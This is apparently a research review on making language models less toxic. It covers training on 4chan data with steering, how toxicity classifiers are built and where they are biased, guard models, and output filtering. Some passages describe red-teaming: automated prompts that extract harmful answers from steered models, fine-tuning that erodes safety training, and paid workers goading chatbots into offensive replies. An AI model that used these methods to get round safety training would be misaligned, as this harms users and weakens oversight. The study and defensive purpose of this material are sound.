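At each strength, the model that had seen 4chan was less toxic. But the same strength did more damage to its predictions, so comparing rows with a similar loss is fairer. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one both gave a loss of nearly 2.9. At that loss, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The probes were trained on ToxiGen texts, which may be why the advantage is much clearer on that benchmark. With weak steering, however, the 4chan model was less toxic on both.

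The better evidence on RealToxicityPrompts comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. After DPO, the clean model scored 29.7 and the model whose training data was 10% 4chan scored 13.0, with almost equal losses of 2.71 and 2.73. The benefit of the 4chan data was much smaller after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good replies, with scores of 28.0 and 25.8.

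Li and colleagues also attacked the steered models with automatically generated prompts designed to extract harmful answers. The attack worked on 46% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the one whose training data included 4chan. The difference of 15 prompts could be due to chance.

### Why more toxic text might help

The proposed explanation is that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to represent it separately from other things. Networks seem to represent concepts as directions in the space of their activations. They have more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

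E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Here v_i is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept's direction doesn't overlap with any other concept's, and 1 means that it shares its direction with another concept. Suppose toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with informal speech. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also pushes them 0.8 units away from informality, so the steered model becomes more formal as well as less toxic.

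The researchers tested the idea on a toy network with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn. With N directions in M dimensions, the largest overlap can't be lower than

√[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

which is 0.43 in this case. The common patterns had an average entanglement of about 0.8. A pattern that was rare in the training data started out more entangled than that and came down towards 0.8 as the researchers added examples of it. By analogy, a model trained on very clean text might represent toxicity mixed up with commoner concepts, and steering would then disturb those too.

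The evidence from the Olmo models is less direct. Probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on clean data. More attention heads also had very accurate probes, which matters because the steering acts only on the heads with the most accurate ones. But probe accuracy measures how well a model separates toxic from harmless text. It does not measure entanglement, which is how much toxicity overlaps with everything else the model represents. Nobody has yet shown that entanglement falls in a real language model as it did in the toy model.

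Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. It rose again at higher shares, though it stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, the score on RealToxicityPrompts was 13.0 at 10%, 13.2 at 15% and 16.0 at 20%. Li and colleagues don't explain this rise. Possibly the base model keeps getting more toxic until the easier correction no longer makes up for it. The researchers advise developers to find the right share by experiment and say that 25% was a deliberate exaggeration.

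### How far the result goes

The models were small, and the largest mixture had about 26 billion tokens. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*, the study of removing hazardous biology, trained on 550 billion. A larger network has more dimensions but also more concepts to represent, so it could need either fewer or more examples to represent toxicity separately.

4chan is a crude stand-in for toxic text. Its posts differ from C4's web pages in length, slang and subject as well as in offensiveness, and any of these differences could have affected the models. The experiment also added toxic text to a filtered corpus, whereas most developers have to decide whether to remove the few per cent that a web crawl already contains. The mixture with 5% 4chan comes closest to that situation. After DPO, the model trained on it scored 19.9 on RealToxicityPrompts, against 29.7 for the clean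 model.

No one seems to have published a direct replication with larger models. The nearest independent support is *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), a study of harmful requests. The researchers initially trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that they had graded for safety from 0 to 5. After safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which is known to weaken safety training. After this fine-tuning, a model initially trained only on text with the safest grade complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the model initially trained on unfiltered text.

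Maini and colleagues infer that a model trained without unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. That may be right, but the safest grade also covers fewer subjects, which could explain part of a five-point difference. *Deep Ignorance* reports further tests on Maini and colleagues' models, in which the filtered versions didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

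*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI behaviour shapes the models trained on it, describes its results as consistent with both papers. It still describes filtering as likely to be useful in some cases, and it proposes removing especially harmful material, adding good examples and putting the rest in context. Its results support the general idea, but it did not test whether training on 4chan data makes insults easier to suppress.

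Filtering can also lose some of its benefit when a model is later fine-tuned. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, found that filtering the training data did little harm to picture quality. However, fine-tuning on entirely safe pictures then made every model more likely to produce unsafe ones, including the model trained on filtered data.

### Removing knowledge and removing a tendency

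Filtering has worked much better at keeping models from learning particular facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers removed text on hazardous biology from the training data, then tried to teach the models the subject by fine-tuning them. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities, but the models could still use hazardous information given in the prompt.

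Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering training data has a larger effect on larger models. They removed medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and they did so by filtering individual tokens. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did little better than guessing.

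*Deep Ignorance* suggests that the difference lies in what the filter has to remove. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small set of documents, so a model that never sees them can't easily work it out. Toxicity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and it doesn't depend on rare facts. The insult "You have the brains of a garden chair" uses only words that any model must know. A model trained on polite text can still combine them, and it may have had less practice at recognizing the result as an insult. The paper presents this explanation as speculation.

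Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on data in which they had replaced medical tokens with a placeholder refused medical questions about twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. They think it only had to distinguish unfamiliar tokens from familiar ones. A model can't recognize toxicity this way, because the words in an insult are familiar from harmless sentences.

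Their result also shows that the method of filtering matters. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Li et al. and Maini et al. also compared whole documents, so some of the problems they found may come from that choice rather than from toxicity itself.

I would not draw the line too sharply either way.

A model that has never seen an obscure slur or a coded antisemitic phrase is unlikely to produce it. Filtering may therefore work better against rare hateful vocabulary than against rudeness in general, though none of these studies tested this.

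### Rewriting or marking text instead of deleting it

Some developers keep the information in an offensive document but present it differently. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite moderately unsafe pages with explanations and context. A bare caption for a postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. Adding these rewrites reduced the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests after the mathematics fine-tuning to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals reduced it to 25.1%, and adding essays on why the requests were harmful reduced it to 20%.

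They also inserted a marker into unsafe passages during pretraining. When the model generates text, a program can check how likely the marker is to come next and drop the candidate continuations where it is most likely. The model is in effect its own toxicity classifier, so no second model has to run. Adding this step lowered the rate to about 8%.

*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to rewrite pairs of posts from 100,000 discussions on 4chan's politics board, to remove the toxicity but keep any useful facts. Rewriting takes far more computation than deleting, because a language model has to generate every replacement.

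*IF-GUIDE* finds the individual tokens that make a model more toxic and suppresses their effect during training, while still using the rest of the document. It finds them with influence functions, which estimate how much a piece of training data contributed to a given behaviour. The method reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten compared with an untreated model, and a much smaller model can do the estimating.

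Developers still use plain filtering alongside post-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes automated filters that removed sexual and other unsuitable content from the pretraining data, followed by separate safety training. The model's developers plan to add filters for specific harms.

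## Training a classifier to score offensiveness

To train a toxicity classifier, a developer collects comments, has several people rate each one, turns the ratings into labels and trains a model to predict the labels for new text. The model returns a score, so the developer must also decide how high a score counts as toxic. A mistake at any of these steps affects every use of the classifier, including filtering training data, steering a language model and measuring the result.

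### Collecting and labelling comments

Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, published two datasets that researchers still use. The older one, the Toxic Comment dataset, contains comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Dan and colleagues put its English training set at about 160,000 comments. The larger one, Civil Comments, has 1.8 million comments from online forums. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*.

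The raters for Civil Comments chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", and 8% of the comments received a toxic label. For 450,000 of the comments, raters also recorded which genders, religions, ethnic groups, sexual orientations and disabilities were mentioned.

People often disagree about whether a text is offensive. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had five online workers rate each of 1,351 tweets. Pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone, and 74% of the time on whether it offended them personally.

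Raw agreement flatters the raters, because two people who call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time without reading carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the tweets, kappa was 0.48 for whether they offended anyone and 0.30 for whether they offended the worker. In the 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 85% of sentences, but they would have agreed on about 72% by chance, so kappa was only 0.46.

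### Turning votes into scores

Suppose three of five raters call a comment toxic. A hard label records only the majority verdict, which is 1 for toxic. A soft label records the share of votes, 0.6. During training, the classifier gives the comment a score s between 0 and 1, and the program adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y ln s + (1 − y) ln(1 − s)]

where y is the label. With a soft label of 0.6, the loss is lowest when the score is also 0.6. With a hard label of 1, it keeps falling as the score approaches 1.

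The choice between soft and hard labels changes what a score means. Suppose 60% of all possible raters would call each of many similar comments toxic. The soft labels average 0.6, so the classifier learns to score the comments at about 0.6. With hard labels, five randomly chosen raters produce a toxic majority 68% of the time, so the score moves towards 0.68. If 80% of raters would call the comments toxic, it moves towards 0.94. A score of 0.94 from a classifier trained on hard labels can therefore reflect the same division of opinion as a score of 0.8 from one trained on soft labels.

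Developers usually start from a pretrained language model, such as Google's BERT, and fine-tune it on the labels. Because toxic comments are rare, a classifier that labeled every comment in Civil Comments harmless would be right 92% of the time. To counter this, developers can give toxic examples more weight in the loss. The classifier then catches more toxic comments, but its scores rise in general, so the scores no longer work as probabilities without a correction.

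### Choosing a threshold

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that no threshold suits every kind of text. The table shows their results for Perspective. The last column, AUC, doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

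| Dataset | Kind of text | Harmless texts flagged | Toxic texts missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Long forum comments | 3.3% | 20.9% | 0.97 |
| HateXplain | Short, explicit posts | 42.3% | 20.6% | 0.70 |
| SBIC | Implied stereotypes | 21.8% | 55.0% | 0.74 |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written, few slurs | 1.2% | 75.4% | 0.83 |

On ToxiGen, Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful statements because it scored them below the threshold. Its AUC was still fairly high, meaning it tended to rank hateful statements above harmless ones, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. On HateXplain it ranked statements poorly, which no choice of threshold can fix.

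The results for Civil Comments probably overstate how well Perspective performs. Hartmann and colleagues kept only the comments whose raters all agreed, which removes the hardest cases. Jigsaw also made both Perspective and the dataset, so Perspective had probably learned from similar comments.

### When toxic text is rare

Hartmann and colleagues balanced their datasets so that half of the texts were toxic, but only about 1.6% of the samples GPT-2 generated without a prompt were toxic.

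Take 10,000 outputs of which 1%, or 100, are toxic. The classifier catches 90% of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It flags 90 toxic texts and 297 harmless ones, 387 in all, so only 23% of the flagged texts are toxic. In general, if r is the share of texts that are toxic, c the share of those that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless texts that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = rc / [rc + (1 − r)f]

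With Perspective's error rates on Civil Comments, 96% of flags are correct when half of the texts are toxic. This share falls to 68% when 8% of the texts are toxic, and to 19% when 1% are.

In the example, the classifier lets through 9,613 texts, of which 10 are toxic, so the share of toxic text drops from 1% to about 0.1%. That reduction may be well worth 297 false alarms if the program can simply generate another reply. False alarms matter more if each flag blocks a user or goes to a human reviewer. For half of its flags to be correct, the classifier could flag at most 0.9% of the harmless texts.

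In practice, false alarms are more common for some subjects and some writers than for others. This arithmetic does not account for that difference, because it spreads false alarms at random across harmless texts.

### Identity terms as a shortcut

A classifier learns any pattern that helps it predict the labels, even one unrelated to offensiveness. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) noticed that Jigsaw's early models gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They traced the problem to the training data, which contained 127,820 labelled Wikipedia comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, because people on the site often used it as an insult.

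*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that 57.4% of the 868 comments containing "gay" in the data released by Dixon and colleagues are toxic. A classifier that raises the score whenever the word appears will be right about most of these comments, and it has few examples from which to learn that the word can be harmless.

To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues put 51 identity terms into sentence templates, half of them toxic ("I hate all ...") and half harmless ("... people are just like everyone else"). This produced 77,000 test sentences. An unbiased classifier should make errors at the same rate for every term, so they added up the differences:

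false-positive difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

FPR is the share of all harmless sentences that the classifier flags, and FPR_t is the share of harmless sentences containing term t that it flags.

To fix this, they rebalanced the data by adding harmless passages from Wikipedia articles for the most affected terms, until the toxic share for each term matched that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short. This took only 4,620 passages and reduced the false-positive difference from 74.13 to 52.94, while adding the same number of random passages raised it slightly, to 77.72. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed, with the AUC going from 0.960 to 0.959.

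The totals are too large for 51 terms in a single model, so they probably cover all ten training runs of each version. If so, the average term's false-positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before rebalancing and about 10 afterwards, a reduction of less than a third.

Borkan and colleagues later compared Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which Jigsaw had trained on rebalanced data. They calculated how often each model scored a toxic sentence about another group higher than a harmless sentence containing a given term. For "homosexual", the figure rose from 43%, which is worse than chance, to 91%. For "gay", it rose from 57% to 84%.

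Those were short template sentences. On real comments, the sixth model was clearly better for most groups when the comments were under 100 characters, but results across all lengths changed little. Jigsaw's extra data consisted mostly of short texts. The model did not improve for groups that received no extra data, such as Black and Asian people, so rebalancing seems to help mainly with the groups and comment lengths the developer adds data for.

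Developers can also keep the data unchanged and give some training examples more weight than others, so that identity terms no longer predict the label. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* reports that this reduced bias about as well as adding or altering data, and didn't require collecting more.

The shortcut was still common in commercial products in 2024. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services they tested often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. Google's text moderation service was the most extreme case. Given 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, of which 200 were harmless, it flagged 385.

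### Dialect

Identity terms are fairly easy to list and rebalance, but dialect is harder because the labels can already be biased. Sap and colleagues studied two collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with the same statistical model that Dodge and colleagues later used to audit C4. In the smaller collection, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive".

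They then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its errors on held-out tweets. The classifier trained on the smaller collection labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive African American English tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive White-aligned English ones. With the larger collection, the corresponding error rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%.

Overall accuracy would have hidden this. The first classifier was right on 94.3% of the African American English tweets and 87.5% of the others. This was possible only because annotators had labelled most of the African American English tweets in that collection offensive. The researchers who assembled it had searched Twitter for words from a hate speech database, which is partly why it contains so few harmless examples.

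The dialect model could be wrong about individual tweets, so Sap and colleagues also ran the classifier on 5.4 million tweets from users who had reported their race. On average, it gave the label "offensive" a probability of 20.0% for tweets by African American users and 13.5% for tweets by white users. The comparison assumes that neither group's tweets are really more offensive.

Perspective had similar trouble. It scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although speakers of African American English use the second sentence with the same neutral meaning.

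Giving annotators more information helps somewhat. In the experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues told some workers which dialect a tweet was probably in and asked them to treat it as a clue to the author's race. These workers said that an African American English tweet could offend someone in 33.1% of ratings, compared with 42.5% when workers didn't have this information. On a scale from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes", the average rating fell from 0.55 to 0.44. Asking directly about the author's likely race had the same effect on the average, and only this version significantly changed whether workers were offended themselves.

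About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also didn't test how much fairer a classifier trained on the labels would be.

### Negation, reclaimed slurs and counterspeech

A classifier can do well on held-out comments and still fail badly on a particular kind of sentence, because the held-out comments have the same gaps as the training data. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of tests to find such failures, after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 organisations that work on online hate. One interviewee described people who have their own posts flagged when they quote an abuser to criticise him.

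The resulting 29 tests contain 3,728 short English texts. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, and the other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble them. For instance, "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked each text, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.93, far higher than for real tweets. The researchers deliberately left out debatable cases such as jokes, so disagreement between people can't explain a classifier's errors on these tests.

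They tested two BERT models, trained on the same two collections of tweets that Sap and colleagues studied, and two commercial products, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows the share of texts each classified correctly.

| Kind of text | BERT (25,000 tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful texts | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| Harmless swearing | 99.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
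| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Counterspeech that refers to hate | 29.1% | 29.8% | 18.4% | 79.4% |

SiftNinja's good results on negation and counterspeech mean little because it flagged almost nothing. Of the other three, Perspective was the best at catching hate but the worst at recognising that negation and counterspeech are harmless. All three handled swearing well, so they had learned more than a list of rude words. But they gave high scores to sentences that named a group next to "die" or "disgusting", even when the grammar reversed the meaning.

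These models date from 2020 and early 2021, and newer ones may do better. The tests can reveal a weakness, but passing them doesn't prove that a classifier will work well on real posts. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends them to ten other languages, leaving out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

Many developers still don't look for such weaknesses. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 hate speech detection studies, only 35.7% of which fully reported an analysis of bias or fairness.

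HateCheck also presents each text by itself, but some texts can't be judged without context. A quoted slur, for example, may be an attack or evidence in a complaint. A developer can give the classifier the preceding messages or information about the speaker, as some earlier BERT-based systems did. For a language model's own output, the most useful context is probably the prompt, which shows whether the user asked for a translation, a quotation or a history lesson. Information about the speaker helps less there because a chatbot doesn't belong to a community that has reclaimed a slur. A classifier that is too strict for people's posts may therefore be about right for a chatbot's replies.

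### Guard models and written policies

Jigsaw has deprecated Perspective, and platforms are turning to large language models to replace it. A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Its developer lists forbidden categories, collects labeled texts, and fine-tunes an existing language model to produce the right label for each one.

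The policies differ a good deal. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories, including hate, privacy and intellectual property. MD-Judge, built on the open model Mistral 7B, has 66 categories in six domains. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for texts whose safety depends on context or the policy.

Google's ShieldGemma returns the probability that a text violates a policy, rather than a label. Its prompt contains the text and the policy in ordinary English. The program reads the logits for "Yes" and "No" as the next token, then applies a softmax to those two to get the probability of a violation.

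With this design, a developer can change the definition of "offensive" by editing a paragraph, whereas an older classifier would need new labels and more training. However, the model may not follow the edited paragraph closely.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested this with 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The researchers compared the majority judgments with the output of four moderation models, four general-purpose language models and Perspective. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. Nearly every system did worse than chance on the n-word, and most did best on "bitch".

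Most of Llama Guard 3's flags were for hate, which its policy defines as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" for characteristics such as race. Reclaimed uses shouldn't meet that definition, but the model gave much the same categories to reclaimed and derogatory posts. WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2, flagged every reclaimed post. It was built to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, so tweets are an unfair test of it.

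Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts. The labels moved closer to the community's for GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation model, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, and further away for Llama 3 and WildChat. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time, because that was the share of posts with reclaimed uses. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were more accurate than that, and only with the definitions.

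For ShieldGemma, the researchers added a sentence stating that reclaimed language doesn't violate the policy. The model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model had become more lenient in general and no better at telling the two apart. The larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests that it may have become slightly better at this, but raising the threshold could have produced some of the gain in F1.

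The low agreement may overstate the problem. The annotators were asked to assume that the author belonged to the group. If the models were not asked to do the same, some of the disagreement is about the author rather than the wording. The models tested were also much less capable than the best models of 2026, which might follow a written policy more closely.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guard models

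Stranisci and colleagues compared both generations of tools by running four training-data filters and three guard models on the same sentences from Common Crawl, all of which mentioned a gender or a region of origin. Two of the filters were word lists, Hatebase and Shutterstock's. The other two were classifiers: one that the developers of the Dolma corpus had trained on Jigsaw's comments, and HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on posts from banned Reddit forums. The guard models were Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard.

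Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. One sentence they would have kept described the characters in a story, including a drag queen apparently based on a late activist.

Those percentages don't measure the tools' error rates in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the 500 sentences to include many on which the tools disagreed, and at least one tool is likely to be wrong about each of those. Two students can't represent the range of opinion about what is harmful, and they didn't always agree with each other. They were also answering a different question from the one the guard models had learned, since a sentence can be worth keeping in a training corpus but unsuitable for a chatbot to write. When harmful text is rare, most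 of the text that even a good classifier flags will be harmless, as in the example with 387 flags.

The audit also compared flag rates for different groups.

| Tool | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's list | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.5% | 25.5% | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
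| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

All three guard models flagged mentions of women and transgender people more often, even though their developers had written different policies. The Dolma classifier, however, showed little difference.

These rates cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, and Shutterstock's list, which is mostly sexual terms, flagged many of them. If sentences about women entered the sample more often because they came from pornography, a guard model that flags sexual content would flag more of them even if it didn't react to the mention of women. The audit can't separate this effect from bias against women. Separating them would require a random sample of ordinary sentences, or pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention.

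## Filtering finished outputs with the classifier

The simplest way to use a toxicity classifier is to leave the language model unchanged and check what it writes. The program generates a complete reply, the classifier scores it, and the reply goes to the user if the score is below a threshold. If the score is too high, the program can return a fixed refusal, or it can discard the reply and generate another, a method called rejection sampling. The program can also generate several replies at the start and return the one with the lowest score, which is called best-of-K sampling or reranking.

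The classifier evaluates the whole reply, including any later clause that turns a hateful sentence into a quotation. Methods that change token probabilities have to act before that clause is written, but they waste less text because they can steer the model away from an insult before it writes one.

### Choosing the threshold, the number of samples and the fallback

Suppose 20% of a model's samples are toxic, and the classifier misses 10% of those and wrongly rejects 3% of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 samples, it accepts 20 toxic and 776 harmless ones, so 2.5% of the accepted outputs are toxic. In general, if r is the share of samples that are toxic, m the share of those that the classifier misses and f the share of harmless samples that it rejects, then

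toxic share of accepted outputs = rm / [rm + (1 − r)(1 − f)]

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. Allowing 400 attempts instead of four leaves the figure at 2.5%, because every accepted output has passed the same test. The limit affects only how often the program runs out of attempts.

The result depends heavily on the prompt. The table shows results for the same classifier on three prompts that lead to toxic text at different rates.

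| Samples that are toxic | Accepted outputs that are toxic | Chance that all four samples fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.0002% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 48% | 44% |

For the worst prompt, nearly half of what passes the filter is toxic, and the program often has nothing acceptable to return after four attempts. Returning the lowest-scoring sample then gives the user an answer, but it relaxes the filter for the riskiest prompts. A refusal is safer, though it blocks harmless replies that the classifier misjudged.

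A stricter threshold reduces the toxic share of accepted outputs but requires more attempts. When 20% of generated samples are toxic, a classifier that missed only 2% of toxic samples but rejected 20% of harmless ones would leave 0.6% of accepted outputs toxic. The program would need an average of 1.55 attempts per accepted output instead of 1.26.

These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the classifier's errors are independent from one attempt to the next. A classifier that misses a politely worded stereotype in one reply will probably miss it in another reply to the same prompt. In best-of-K sampling, more samples give the program more harmless replies to choose from, but picking the lowest score also favours replies whose offensiveness the classifier underestimates, so the program may choose a polite stereotype over a harmless joke that contains a swearword.

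### Four samples and a threshold of 0.01

Welbl and colleagues tested a filter of this kind on the same 1.4-billion-parameter model they used to study data filtering. They fine-tuned BERT on soft labels from Civil Comments, so a score of 0.01 means the classifier predicts that about one rater in 100 would object. The program generated up to four samples and stopped at the first that scored below 0.01. If none did, it returned the lowest-scoring sample rather than refusing.

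Perspective then scored the outputs, and the table gives toxicity probability. In the rows with an output filter, the filter was applied to each of the 25 continuations per prompt before Perspective scored them.

| Method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Strictest data filter | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
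| Mildest data filter and output filter | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Strictest data filter and output filter | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The output filter did better than the strictest data filter, which had required training a new model on 22% of the documents. Combining the two helped further, especially after toxic prompts. This makes sense because a model that writes fewer toxic samples is less likely to write four in a row.

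Human raters rated the filtered text about as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt as the unfiltered text, with differences of one percentage point or less. They also rated it less toxic on average.

The automatic scores may still overstate how well the filter works. Welbl and colleagues chose a separate classifier for evaluation so that they wouldn't be testing Perspective against its own scores, but both classifiers probably learned from similar comments and miss some of the same toxic text, which then counts as a success for the filter.

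### How average loss can hide a suppressed topic

A developer might check for side effects by measuring prediction loss, as researchers do after filtering training data, but Welbl and colleagues showed that this check can miss even severe side effects.

Take a filter that accepts every unflagged text but accepts a flagged one only with a small probability e, so that the program can't loop forever. If the model writes text x with probability p(x), the filtered system writes it with probability

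p′(x) = p(x)c(x) / Z

where c(x) is the chance of accepting x, either 1 or e, and Z is the average chance of acceptance over everything the model writes. Since c(x) is at least e and Z is at most 1, p′(x) is at least e times p(x). Taking negative logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens n gives

increase in loss per token ≤ ln(1/e) / n

With e = 0.25 and a text of 20 tokens, the increase is at most 0.07. That holds for any classifier, however biased.

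Their example is a classifier that flags every text about female actors. To suppress the topic almost completely, e has to be tiny, such as one in 100 million. In a 20-token text, the bound is then 0.92 per token, which a developer could easily notice. In a 1,000-token article it is only 0.018, less than the 0.03 that the mildest data filter added on the least toxic documents, even though the system would almost never produce an article about female actors. The loss per token is so small because the filter makes one decision about the whole document, and the calculation averages the penalty over all the tokens.

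Welbl and colleagues also calculated upper limits on the loss increase for Wikipedia sentences about different groups. With a threshold of 0.2 and e at one in 100 million, the limits were no higher than 0.01. With the threshold of 0.01 used in their main experiment, the limits were between 0.21 and 0.30. If the sentences averaged 25 tokens, the stricter filter rejected between 29% and 41% of them, although Wikipedia sentences about actors and ethnic groups are rarely offensive.

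A large difference in loss between groups is a warning sign, but a small one does not rule out a problem. A more informative test is to request harmless text about each group and count how often the filter rejects it.

### Chatbots that change the subject

A chatbot needs something else to say when a classifier rejects its reply. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, using BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. Their classifier checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If it flagged either, the chatbot could apologise for not knowing what to say or suggest a topic picked at random from a list of 1,087 safe ones. In one test, a user wrote about making fun of old people, and the chatbot suggested talking about the singer Gary Numan.

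To find weaknesses, the researchers paid people to goad chatbots into offensive replies over 14-turn conversations. Many people began with obvious profanity, which existing classifiers already caught. When the researchers told them to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead, they wrote fewer unsafe messages and drew more unsafe replies from the chatbots. The researchers collected 5,784 conversations and used most of them to train a new classifier that also read the preceding turns.

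They then tested several versions on 180 conversations held back from training. The last column shows how often each version changed the subject when people chatted with it normally.

| System | Acceptable replies to hostile users | Subject changes in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot alone | 55.0% | None |
| With an older classifier | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| With a new standard classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% |
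| With a classifier trained on hostile chats | 94.4% | 0.3% |

The best classifier was both safer and less intrusive, so the two goals needn't conflict. People comparing whole conversations showed no significant preference for BlenderBot alone over any of the three filtered versions. The 94.4% figure would probably be lower in real use, because the test conversations came from the same collection exercise as the training data. The results also combine the checks on users and on replies, so they don't isolate the output filter's effect.

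A filter for sensitive topics such as politics and religion was less successful. It changed the subject in 8% of ordinary replies, and people preferred the unfiltered chatbot by 63% to 37%. Adding the standard safety classifier to the topic filter removed that preference, a result Xu and colleagues couldn't explain.

They also list practical objections to a separate filter. It needs extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filter out. But a developer can improve the filter without retraining the chatbot.

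### Guard models and moderation services

Developers now often use guard models as output filters. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are available to download, so a developer can run them alongside any language model. They cover many harms besides offensive language, so a guard model can score well on average but perform poorly on insults.

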